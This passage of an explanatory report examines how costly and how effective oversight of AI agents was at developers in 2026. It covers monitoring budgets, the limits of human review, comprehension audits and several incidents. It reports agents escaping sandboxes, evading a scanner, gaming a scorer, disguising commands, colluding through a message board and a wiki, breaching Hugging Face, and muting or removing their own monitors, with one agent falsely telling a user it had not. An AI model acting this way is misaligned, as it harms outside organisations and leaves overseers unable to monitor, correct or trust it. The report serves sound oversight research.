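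In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a roadmap for monitoring its internal agents. Srikumar and Nguyen quote Google as expecting that "it will take increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them".

### Logs, staff and upkeep

Besides compute, monitoring requires storage, and the cost depends heavily on which records a company keeps. Suppose an agent's task produces 200,000 tokens of text. At about four bytes per token, the transcript takes up less than a megabyte, and a million such tasks a day would produce 800 gigabytes, which a large company can easily afford to store. Storing the model's activations takes far more space. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations per layer, at two bytes each, produces two megabytes for every token, or 400 gigabytes for the one task.

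A company would therefore normally run probes while the model works and discard most of the activations. If it later trains a better probe, it would have to run the old text through the model again to apply the new probe. Srikumar and Nguyen's warning about the cost of logging everything is more convincing for activations, network data and the processing of all these records than for plain transcripts.

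They point out that cybersecurity firms cut logging costs by sampling, for instance by recording one network packet in every thousand. This works for measuring traffic, but the same rate would miss 99.9% of isolated bad actions by agents. They also suggest monitoring high-stakes work more heavily than low-stakes work, which suits agents better. A company can safely spend less on monitoring an agent that summarises meeting notes than one that checks loan applications.

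Staffing limits monitoring more than storage does. OpenAI's August rules called for paging its safety, security and research teams after a highest-priority alert, and pausing the activity if they couldn't conclusively rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Keeping one person on shift at all hours takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. By October, Diario TI reports, false alarms still kept OpenAI from running alerts around the clock for all its work. Only alerts from frontier training could wake someone at night. Alerts for most other traffic ran only during working hours, and those for internal Codex traffic were switched off. More compute would help only if it reduced the false alarms.

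Customers do some of the work of responding to flagged cases. OpenAI's staff don't routinely review cases that the system flags in external use. In products that support it, the system can pause the conversation and give the user information to review. Business customers can also send alerts to their own security teams. Customers may have to pay people to respond even if they pay nothing for the monitoring compute.

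Engineers have to redo much of their work for each new model. A probe learns patterns in one model's activations, so a new model generally needs new probes. Changing the reviewer may mean rewriting its prompt. Tests also become outdated. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a simulated environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that evidence good enough to trust one generation may not be enough for its successor. OpenAI also uses considerable compute to run auditing agents that search for ways a model might misbehave.

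Astra has created more work than the usual updates. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's warning that further losses of this kind could soon make it much less confident in its current monitoring. The company is investigating alternatives to reading the chain of thought, including activation-based methods. If these work, future monitors might need less compute than today's reviewers, but OpenAI would first have to pay for the research and show that the new monitors catch as much.

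Other engineering work fixes ordinary mistakes. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the version of OpenAI's system that ran until 21 July. They found about 10% of the Codex traffic it was supposed to cover may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the monitor didn't check when agents summarised their earlier work. Greater capability didn't create this gap, although a more capable agent would be better able to exploit it.

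Monitoring also depends on security work that the 20% figure doesn't include. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI required stronger isolation for code that models write, cut riskier work off from the internet, and began improving how it collects security logs. Engineers reviewed research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI says that meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount.

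Adapting monitors to a new model costs about the same however many tasks the model does. If the work costs $10 million (an invented figure) and the model completes 100 million tasks, the adaptation adds 10 cents to the cost of each task. If the developer replaces the model after 50 million tasks, it adds 20 cents. This part of oversight therefore costs less per task when models are used heavily and more when they are replaced often.

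### Has the cost per task risen?

No developer appears to have published what monitoring costs across successive generations of models, so the public evidence doesn't show that the cost per task has risen. OpenAI has disclosed enough to compare its monitoring designs, but not their costs. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a single monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed the sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people. The monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, according to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. Seven months later, OpenAI was running four layers of monitoring over a much wider range of work.

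The newer system is more complicated, but it doesn't necessarily add more overhead per task. In the hypothetical budget, using three monitoring layers instead of a reviewer that reads everything cuts the overhead from 51.5% to 7.5%.

The total compute used for monitoring has very probably risen, because OpenAI extended monitoring to work that previously had none and its staff now give agents far more to do. If monitoring overhead stays at 20% and agents do twelve times as many hours of work at the same compute per hour, monitoring uses twelve times as much compute. The compute used to monitor each task can also rise while the percentage stays the same. If people give agents longer tasks that use ten times the compute, monitoring each one at 20% also takes ten times the compute.

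A fair comparison would measure the overhead of monitoring an older and a newer model on the same kind of work, with monitors that catch the same share of bad actions and raise the same number of false alarms. OpenAI's 20% figure is an average over many workloads, and the company hasn't published what share of bad actions that monitoring catches.

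## How much AI work can people still review?

A developer can buy more computing power for its monitors, but its staff have limited time, and hiring adds reviewers slowly. In 2026, OpenAI's researchers increased the amount of work they gave to agents far faster than any company could train new reviewers. Unless each hour of agent work takes less time to check, people will review a shrinking share of it.

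### From 24 minutes to four and a half hours

By October 2026, the average OpenAI researcher was running 5.7 "agent-workdays" of AI work every day. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on data that OpenAI published in November, defines an agent-workday as eight hours of continuous running. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), compared this figure of nearly six days with about half a day at the start of the year, according to Inc. Russia.

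The table shows how long a researcher would spend on review each day if reviewing the work took a tenth as long as doing it. It also shows how much review time each hour of agent work would get if she could spare only two hours a day. The August figure is only roughly comparable because it comes from OpenAI's September report, which counted agent-workdays per day of human labour across the whole research organisation.

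| 2026 | Agent-workdays | Agent hours | Review at a tenth of that time | Attention per agent hour, with two hours for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year | 0.5 | 4 | 24 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Mid-August | 3.1 | 24.8 | 2 hours 29 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| October | 5.7 | 45.6 | 4 hours 34 minutes | 2.6 minutes |

The October load would take more than half of an eight-hour day to review, and that may be an underestimate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives the 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day. If that average includes weekends and researchers review only on weekdays, each weekday brings about eight agent-workdays to check, which would take more than six hours.

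Infobae also dates the lower figure to May, not to the start of the year. OpenAI's September report fits either date, since it says only that until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. If May is right, the elevenfold increase took about five months.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that an hour of agent time equals an hour of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that agent-workdays measure how long agents run, not how many days of research they complete. An agent might write a day's worth of code in twenty minutes, which would take much longer than two minutes to review. It might also spend six hours watching a training run and produce a one-line report. OpenAI's researchers use agents for both kinds of work, so growth in running time is a rough guide to how much review work has grown.

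The heaviest users of AI agents run more work than anyone can watch as it happens. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that by June, the top 1% of users at the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day across several agents. In October, two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times, and more than a tenth ran at least sixteen. A person who split their attention equally among sixteen agents would have less than four minutes an hour for each.

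Over the six months to July, people stepped in to help these agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Stepping in is a form of oversight, but a person can do it without reading any of the agent's code, for example by telling the agent to try again because the result looks wrong.

### How closely people still read the work

Some researchers say they no longer read much code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam of OpenAI as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also cites Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

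These are individual remarks and a forecast, but Bodkin and colleagues also looked at leading open-source AI projects, where reviews are public. Up to June 2026, the projects produced more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. People wrote far fewer still per line on code from accounts that run many automated agents.

The fall in comments per line is what one would expect if reviewers had run out of time, but it doesn't prove that they read less carefully. Better code needs fewer corrections, and automated checks may catch the small faults that people used to comment on. Open-source projects are among the few places where outsiders can look for such a fall.

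Approval rates would be a poor measure of whether review is keeping up. If reviewers approved the same share of twice as many changes and later had to undo no larger a share, they might have kept up, or they might have stopped finding faults, since someone has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a proposal for companies to trace serious defects back to the people and systems that reviewed them, and to record how long each defect took to surface. These records would better distinguish the two cases, but only after the defects had caused some damage.

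Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI examined the system around coding agents inside AI companies, including the reviewers, monitoring and policies. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that they used three safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants. These methods are used to find failures caused by interactions between parts, even when each part does its job. The researchers applied them to a generic developer they constructed from public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

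They found that review often comes too late to prevent anything. Anthropic and OpenAI monitored internal coding agents after a session ended, so the risk score could arrive after a colleague had approved the code and merged it into the main program. OpenAI said it reviewed about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, after a delay of about 30 minutes. This is hard to reconcile with METR and Redwood Research's finding that about 10% of the traffic may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

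At Anthropic, people read about thirty summaries a week at the end of a layered pipeline. If each took ten minutes (a figure assumed for illustration), that would be five hours of reading a week across the company. Thirty could be enough if the automated layers reliably pass on the worst cases. But the pipeline failed to bring two accidental mass deletions by Mythos Preview to researchers' attention, even though its monitoring had flagged both.

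People who review an agent's code usually see the agent's own account of it first. According to the Oxford and SaferAI researchers, this account biases even a sharp reviewer towards the agent's view of what the change is for. In the billing example, "restored database access for the nightly test" would be true but would leave out that the agent used a borrowed password. A reviewer who read the code and the action log first would be more likely to ask how the agent got access.

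The same researchers describe a slower problem. Agents write tests and documentation as well as code, and reviewers come to treat existing work as normal. If the agents consistently miss a kind of error, their tests will miss it too. Companies also add exceptions to permissions, drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave their review rules as they are while the number of changes grows. Each decision can be sensible on its own, but all of them reduce the margin of safety.

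The analysis relies on public descriptions of how the companies work, so it may miss safeguards they haven't disclosed or overrate procedures that staff ignore. One of its methods assumes that everyone in the system is doing their best under pressure. If an agent is deliberately working around its controls, that assumption fails and the situation would be worse than the analysis suggests.

### Why people check reliable systems less

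Besides having limited time, people pay less attention to a system that is usually right, a tendency known as automation complacency. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews decades of research on this tendency and argues that AI agents create the same conditions for it.

A reviewer who checks 20 changes a day and finds a fault in one of every ten gets two reminders a day that careful reading is worthwhile. If the agent improves until only one change in a thousand has a fault, she will wait ten working weeks, on average, for the next one. Nearly all her careful reading will turn up nothing. When decisions become routine, people make them quickly and by habit, and Mitchell and colleagues report that people don't easily switch back to slow, deliberate thinking in the middle of a task.

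Agents that keep asking for permission make this worse. After enough harmless requests, users approve the next one without paying attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. Some experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. SpecBench showed how risky it is to rely on tests this way.

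Greater reliability can make reviewers relax so much that more faults get through. In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 changes, and 10% of them contain a fault. The reviewer catches 80% of the faults, so 20 get through. A better agent makes the same number of changes with faults in only 4% of them, but the reviewer has relaxed and catches 40% of the faults, so 24 get through.

More faults get through whenever the share of faults that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the fault rate falls. In the example, the missed share tripled while the fault rate fell by a factor of 2.5.

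The harm complacency can do in this way has a limit. A reviewer who started out missing 20% of the faults can at worst miss all of them, a fivefold increase. If the agent's fault rate falls by more than a factor of five and the amount of work stays the same, fewer faults get through even when nobody reads anything. At OpenAI the number of changes grew elevenfold, so the fault rate would have to fall more than 55-fold to guarantee that fewer get through.

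Checking a reliable agent less is often sensible, because the reviewer can spend the time on something riskier. It becomes dangerous when she also trusts the agent to avoid kinds of failure that its record doesn't cover. A thousand changes without a bug are good evidence that an agent's code is reliable, but much weaker evidence that it won't use a password it finds, especially if it never came across one while making those changes.

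Reviewers may also lose the skills they need to catch errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, so the operator is least prepared when she has to intervene. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), cited by Bodkin and colleagues, developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they didn't work significantly faster.

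The participants in those experiments were learners, and some of the other evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from essay writing or older kinds of automation. In their position paper, they describe the evidence on AI agents as still emerging. It would be surprising if the effect disappeared with agents, but nobody yet knows how large it is among experienced researchers at an AI company.

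### Sampling and closer attention

Mitchell and colleagues want agents to pause at important points and give users the information they need to think a decision through. They also want companies to rotate reviewers, train them to notice their own fatigue and help them keep their skills. These measures should make each hour of review more effective, but they don't add hours, and pauses and rotation both take time. They therefore can't make up for an elevenfold increase in work.

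When people can't read everything, they can check a sample. Suppose reviewers have time to check 200 randomly chosen changes a week, 5% of all changes contain a serious fault, and they spot every fault in the changes they check.

| Changes per week | Share checked | Faults found | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| 22,000 | 0.9% | 10 | 1,090 |

A sample of 200 changes estimates the fault rate equally well in both rows, with a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, whether it is drawn from 2,000 changes or 22,000. A company could therefore learn that its agents had become less reliable without hiring more reviewers. But when the volume is high, checking a sample of fixed size removes almost none of the faults. Sampling can help a company decide whether to trust an agent with a type of work, but it is very unlikely to catch any one harmful change.

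The company could also plant faults among the changes and count how many the reviewers catch. This would measure their miss rate, which can't be measured from a sample if reviewers overlook the faults in it. It would also keep faults common enough for careful reading to seem worthwhile. But someone would have to write convincing faults and make sure none reached a working system.

### Asking people to explain their own work

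Bodkin and colleagues propose testing how well people understand their work instead of testing the code. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to a training method, and questions the people responsible for it. They must answer without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.

The team must show that it thoroughly understands the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it. It needs only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field understands. Different members can understand different parts, as long as someone understands each key aspect.

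A team that fails would have to stop work on the contribution, and on any release that depends on it, until it fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and have to roll back affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for overseeing frontier AI that requires people to show they understand what they are building before development can continue. Anthropic's measure of how much research Claude "leads", for example, requires a person to supervise and approve the work but not to understand it.

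The number of audits doesn't have to grow with the amount of code, because one contribution can include hundreds of agent runs. Detecting a widespread problem also doesn't take many audits. If teams don't understand 20% of their contributions, ten random audits have an 89% chance of finding at least one of them. If the share is 5%, the chance falls to 40%.

The audits could therefore take little time. People would need much more time to understand their work well enough to pass, and an audit does nothing to reduce that. A researcher responsible for 45 hours of agent work a day would have to study it, give the agents less to do, or risk failing the audit. The scheme would counter complacency. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments in which people checked automated advice more thoroughly when they felt accountable for the outcome. But it would solve the volume problem mainly by slowing development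 to a pace that people can follow, and a company that expects its rivals not to slow down has a strong reason to refuse the scheme.

A team can also understand its contribution without knowing everything the agents did to produce it. It could explain its experiment perfectly and still have missed one unauthorised login among thousands of steps.

### Handing review to other models

Only automated review can grow as fast as the agents' output. If an AI reviewer or a set of layered monitors cleared nine-tenths of the work, a researcher would have about four and a half hours of agent work left to check each day. If checking takes a tenth as long as the work itself, she would spend 27 minutes a day on review, close to the load at the start of the year.

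Some OpenAI staff already work this way. Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher known online as roon, who wrote that there was no choice but to have another copy of Astra read Astra's output, and that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. The second copy can miss faults because it shares the first one's blind spots, and no person would then look at them. In its letter, AISI warns about the limits of current safety techniques and raises the possibility that such errors could affect the development of the next generation of models.

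When one company's AI reviews code written by another company's AI, the two should make more independent mistakes. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software but can't judge if the* describes a project in which Claude Code and Codex took turns writing and reviewing code to move about 10,000 lines of an immunology program to a new software framework. The project was one of eight case studies in a field report by OpenAI and academic partners. In these studies, agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but couldn't reliably judge whether the results were scientifically correct, so much of the human work shifted from writing code to verifying it.

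Another of the projects shows how people can verify a lot of code without reading it. The team rebuilt STAR, a genetics program with more than 20,000 lines of code, in another programming language. They then ran both versions on 10,000 short stretches of yeast DNA. The outputs matched in more than 99.8% of cases, leaving fewer than 20 disagreements for somebody to look into. Designing such a comparison takes about the same human effort whether the program has 2,000 lines or 200,000.

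This works because the old program supplies the right answers, at least for the kinds of input the team thought to compare. A new training method or an unexpected experimental result has no earlier version to check against. OpenAI's staff still consider themselves better than agents at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some complained to the company about "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone builds on it.

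For work of that kind, a company that won't rely on AI reviewers can still limit how much its agents do. If review takes a tenth of the agents' running time, a researcher who spends two hours a day on it can keep up with 20 agent-hours, or two and a half agent-workdays. That is less than half of what the average OpenAI researcher was running in October, and the value of the work given up would count as part of the burden of oversight.

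## What did the incidents of 2026 show about oversight in use?

In 2026, agents from several AI developers broke out of test environments, attacked outside organisations or weakened the systems used to monitor them. These incidents show how oversight performs when the misbehaviour isn't staged. In the largest, the July attack on Hugging Face, the monitors that could have caught the agents weren't running, and staff who received other warnings let the tests continue. A smaller case at OpenAI is the closest to a comparison of weaker and stronger models under the same safeguards.

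### A model that kept trying

OpenAI built a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods, and announced in May that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when staff used the model internally, with limited access and some monitoring.

One task came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the contest instructions were to submit them on the code-sharing site GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and submitted its result publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and later used it in record-breaking entries.

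In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked its first attempt, so it found a way around the scanner, openly describing what it was doing. OpenAI's controls judged each action separately, and each could look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI's release tests had missed all this. The company noticed the behaviour during the monitored use, though it doesn't say how quickly, and paused access. It then wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

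OpenAI checked the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating may be partly due to luck.

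The sandbox had presumably been just as weak when earlier models used it, but they never found a way out, so OpenAI had little reason to think it needed a better one. OpenAI also needed new tests and a new kind of monitor for the new model, so oversight took more work when the model changed. However, OpenAI gives examples without rates, and it had trained this model to persist. An equally capable model without that training might have given up too.

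The blog thezvi objected that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI's answer is that developers should release models to a few users first and be ready to pause, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It published this advice on 20 July, the day its staff found evidence linking its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

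Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 8 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents in a new round of ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, and others used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI had turned off many of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

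On 26 August, OpenAI published its account of what followed, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The same day, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, published another, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a service that supplied software packages to the test environments. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

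The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to also check how they had got those answers, and they tried to learn how to fool it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face more for this reason than to steal solutions. The agents reached the internet, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed, and entered the company's production systems on 11 July. About 700 agents took part, running code on 41 servers and downloading four private code repositories.

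Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some refused to join, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly took part. They gained nothing from it, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how they had found their answers.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to a blog post by Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI didn't disclose its part in the attack until 21 July.

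OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to work out what its agents were doing:

| Date | Signal | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July response didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but let the test continue |
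| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of the package service, which agents had overloaded | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control, took the service offline and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Staff investigated and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert of 19 July concerned a break-in to OpenAI's own systems. That break-in had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, so the connection to OpenAI would probably have come out anyway, but perhaps later.

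OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had chain-of-thought monitors on many of its frontier training runs and on most internal use of coding agents. It hadn't extended them to these tests, even though the tests ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The attack is therefore weak evidence that current monitors fail against capable agents, and much stronger evidence that a developer can have a useful monitor and not use it where it is needed.

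Stopping the agents also took several days. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of internal models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

### Working out what the agents had done

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the company used a Chinese open-weight model to help because American commercial models declined to.

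Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts. They concentrated on the week of the attack, and their brief excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, by making one command look like another. The disguises were small in scale and meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two statements may refer to different records. An investigator who can't fully trust a transcript has to check it against other logs, and Wijk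 and colleagues already had to reconstruct message times.

The investigators had two advantages that may not last. First, the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Second, the team had no strong reason to suspect that the AI systems helping them would sabotage the work, one investigator says in a post archived by The Code. The investigator concludes that understanding such incidents "looks like it is going to get harder".

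METR wants future investigations to establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months.

### What a replay can show

In October, OpenAI reported that it had replayed the recorded attack with its expanded monitoring in place. Diario TI reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came about ten days after the escape. OpenAI believes an alert at 30 minutes would have given staff time to stop the agents before they reached outside services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Nobody outside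 the company has published a check of the result.

The replay shows that the new system can recognise this attack, which is a reasonable minimum to expect. It provides little evidence that the system would recognise the next one, because OpenAI had used hindsight during its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved.

Suppose the new monitor is either good at catching unfamiliar misbehaviour or good only at catching what OpenAI has seen before, and that the two are equally likely. A generally good monitor would catch the replayed attack 99% of the time, and a narrow one 95%. After a successful replay, the probability that the monitor is generally good is

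0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) = 51%.

The replay moved the probability that the monitor is generally good by one percentage point. An unfamiliar attack would be a much better test. If a generally good monitor would catch it 90% of the time and a narrow one 30%, a success would raise the probability to 75%. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two tests doesn't depend on the exact values, because a test can only distinguish two monitors if they would probably get different results.

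Agents in a recording also can't react to being watched. The agents in July wrote out their plans, but GPT-6 Astra wrote less when OpenAI told it about a monitor. An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. Staff received an alert on 27 June, correctly traced it to the agents, and let them continue.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run couldn't find some biographical information with its search tools. A network misconfiguration let it reach a public chatbot on the internet. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

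The response was slower. According to Srugim's *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה*, a Hebrew news report, an automatic mechanism for stopping the run failed, and the run continued until an employee stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the first detection. The agent sent the chatbot at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France.

This is better evidence for the monitoring than the replay, because OpenAI hadn't rehearsed the case. The monitors detected the behaviour, although it resembled the July escapes that OpenAI had tuned them to find. If the alert in July had come 30 hours before the breach, a delay of two and a half hours would still have left time to stop it. The same delay would be too long for an agent that could do serious damage within an hour.

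OpenAI closed the gap with two separate blocks, either of which should be enough on its own, and paused much of its work with its most capable models. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that frontier training restarted on 1 October and now runs without live internet access. OpenAI then had its own agents attack the new setup. They found more ways out of their virtual machines, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. Developers can therefore reduce some of the extra oversight work that capable models create by first using those models to search for weaknesses.

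### Incidents that outsiders or later reviews brought to light

In June, OpenAI's agents used a small German wiki to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* reports that no automated system caught them. A moderator noticed the strange edits and restored the front page nine times. The activity stopped on 22 June, but the moderator spent five more weeks cleaning up. Four outside researchers later found the episode by asking where an agent with restricted internet access might leave a message. OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident and called it misalignment, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

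Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that models accessed real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, three months or more after the earliest case.

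Even at AISI, whose job includes testing dangerous models, agents acted against real people in the August incident. OpenAI has also reported that its agents hacked or interfered with US government websites.

In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which coding agents weakened its monitoring during ordinary engineering work. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* dates them to 3 and 6 October. In the first, a researcher had told an agent not to post messages in Slack, and the agent eventually applied the instruction to safety alerts too. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them. In the second, an agent removed the monitor from a program it was moving, then told the user it hadn't.

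Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that neither case received the severity rating that pages the security team immediately, and nothing stopped either run automatically. OpenAI has also seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched new work with monitoring switched off. It has told its automatic reviewer to block such changes. OpenAI says it can't yet satisfactorily explain the behaviour, which could come from a poor understanding of why monitoring matters or a tendency to evade it.

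These two cases caused no reported damage outside the company, but they bear more directly on monitoring than the Hugging Face attack does. In July, OpenAI had left its monitors off, whereas in October agents turned off or muted monitors that OpenAI had put in place.

### Which causes grow with capability?

Much of what went wrong in 2026 came from the kinds of mistakes companies made long before they had AI agents. OpenAI gave many agents impossible tasks and a shared set of credentials, and connected their supposedly isolated environments to a service that could reach the internet. Its staff didn't pass on an early warning. The September escape and Anthropic's breaches both involved misconfigurations.

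Some security specialists regard the Hugging Face attack mainly as a failure of this kind. Jake Williams, quoted by Tom's Hardware, called it a control failure because a model that could do what these agents did wasn't fully contained. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI, quoted by The Stack, considers the agents' access to the package service unnecessary. The Stack also cites a Financial Times report that someone had warned OpenAI its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

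They are right that better engineering could have prevented the attack. But the same mistake becomes more dangerous when a more capable model can find it. If N agents work in an environment with k flaws, and each agent has a chance q of finding any particular flaw, the chance that at least one gets out is

1 − (1 − q)^(kN),

as long as the agents search independently. Take five flaws and 10,000 agents (invented figures). If a weaker model finds a given flaw once in a million runs, the chance of an escape is about 5%. If a stronger model finds it once in 10,000 runs, the chance is over 99%, and fixing four of the five flaws would only bring it down to 63%. Agents that share their discoveries make matters worse, because one success can help hundreds of others.

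The company in this example needs much better engineering to stay as safe as it was, even though it hasn't become more careless. OpenAI's long-running model fits this pattern, since it found a weakness that earlier models hadn't. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents found and combined several previously unknown flaws, which a weaker model probably couldn't have done.

Training and computing time mattered too. The internal model that led the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. OpenAI had trained the internal model for persistence and teamwork, and some of that training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into where OpenAI stored the original, copied it and earned a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing increased during a training run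 that contributed to the model. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

Persistence and teamwork also make agents useful for long projects, so developers will keep training for them. Developers can avoid rewarding the cheating they notice. But OpenAI says the cheating it sees has become more complex as its models have improved, which suggests that noticing it will take more work.

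### Why the number of incidents is a poor guide

The number of reported incidents rose sharply in 2026, but it would have risen even if agents had behaved exactly as before. The count depends on four things:

reported incidents = tasks × incidents per task × share noticed × share disclosed.

Suppose a company gives its agents ten times as much work, notices 40% of incidents instead of 20%, and discloses half of those instead of a quarter. It will report forty times as many incidents, even if its agents misbehave at the same rate per task.

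All three of these changes probably happened in 2026, though nobody has measured the last two. OpenAI's staff gave agents much more work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched millions of old runs for misbehaviour and found cases it had missed. Engadget notes that AI companies also promised to report incidents better. Disclosure is still uneven, and an expert quoted by Scientific American thinks some companies may have been less forthcoming than OpenAI.

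Developers could make the counts more useful by publishing how much work their agents did and what share of it they monitored. Outsiders could then estimate the rate of detected incidents in monitored work and compare that rate from one model to the next.

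## Does developers' concern rise with capability?

If developers' concern rose with capability, they would take more precautions each time their models improved, whether or not anything had gone wrong. They did take more precautions in 2026, but that year's serious incidents, pressure for new laws and record-breaking stock market listing, the largest ever, could also have been the reason.

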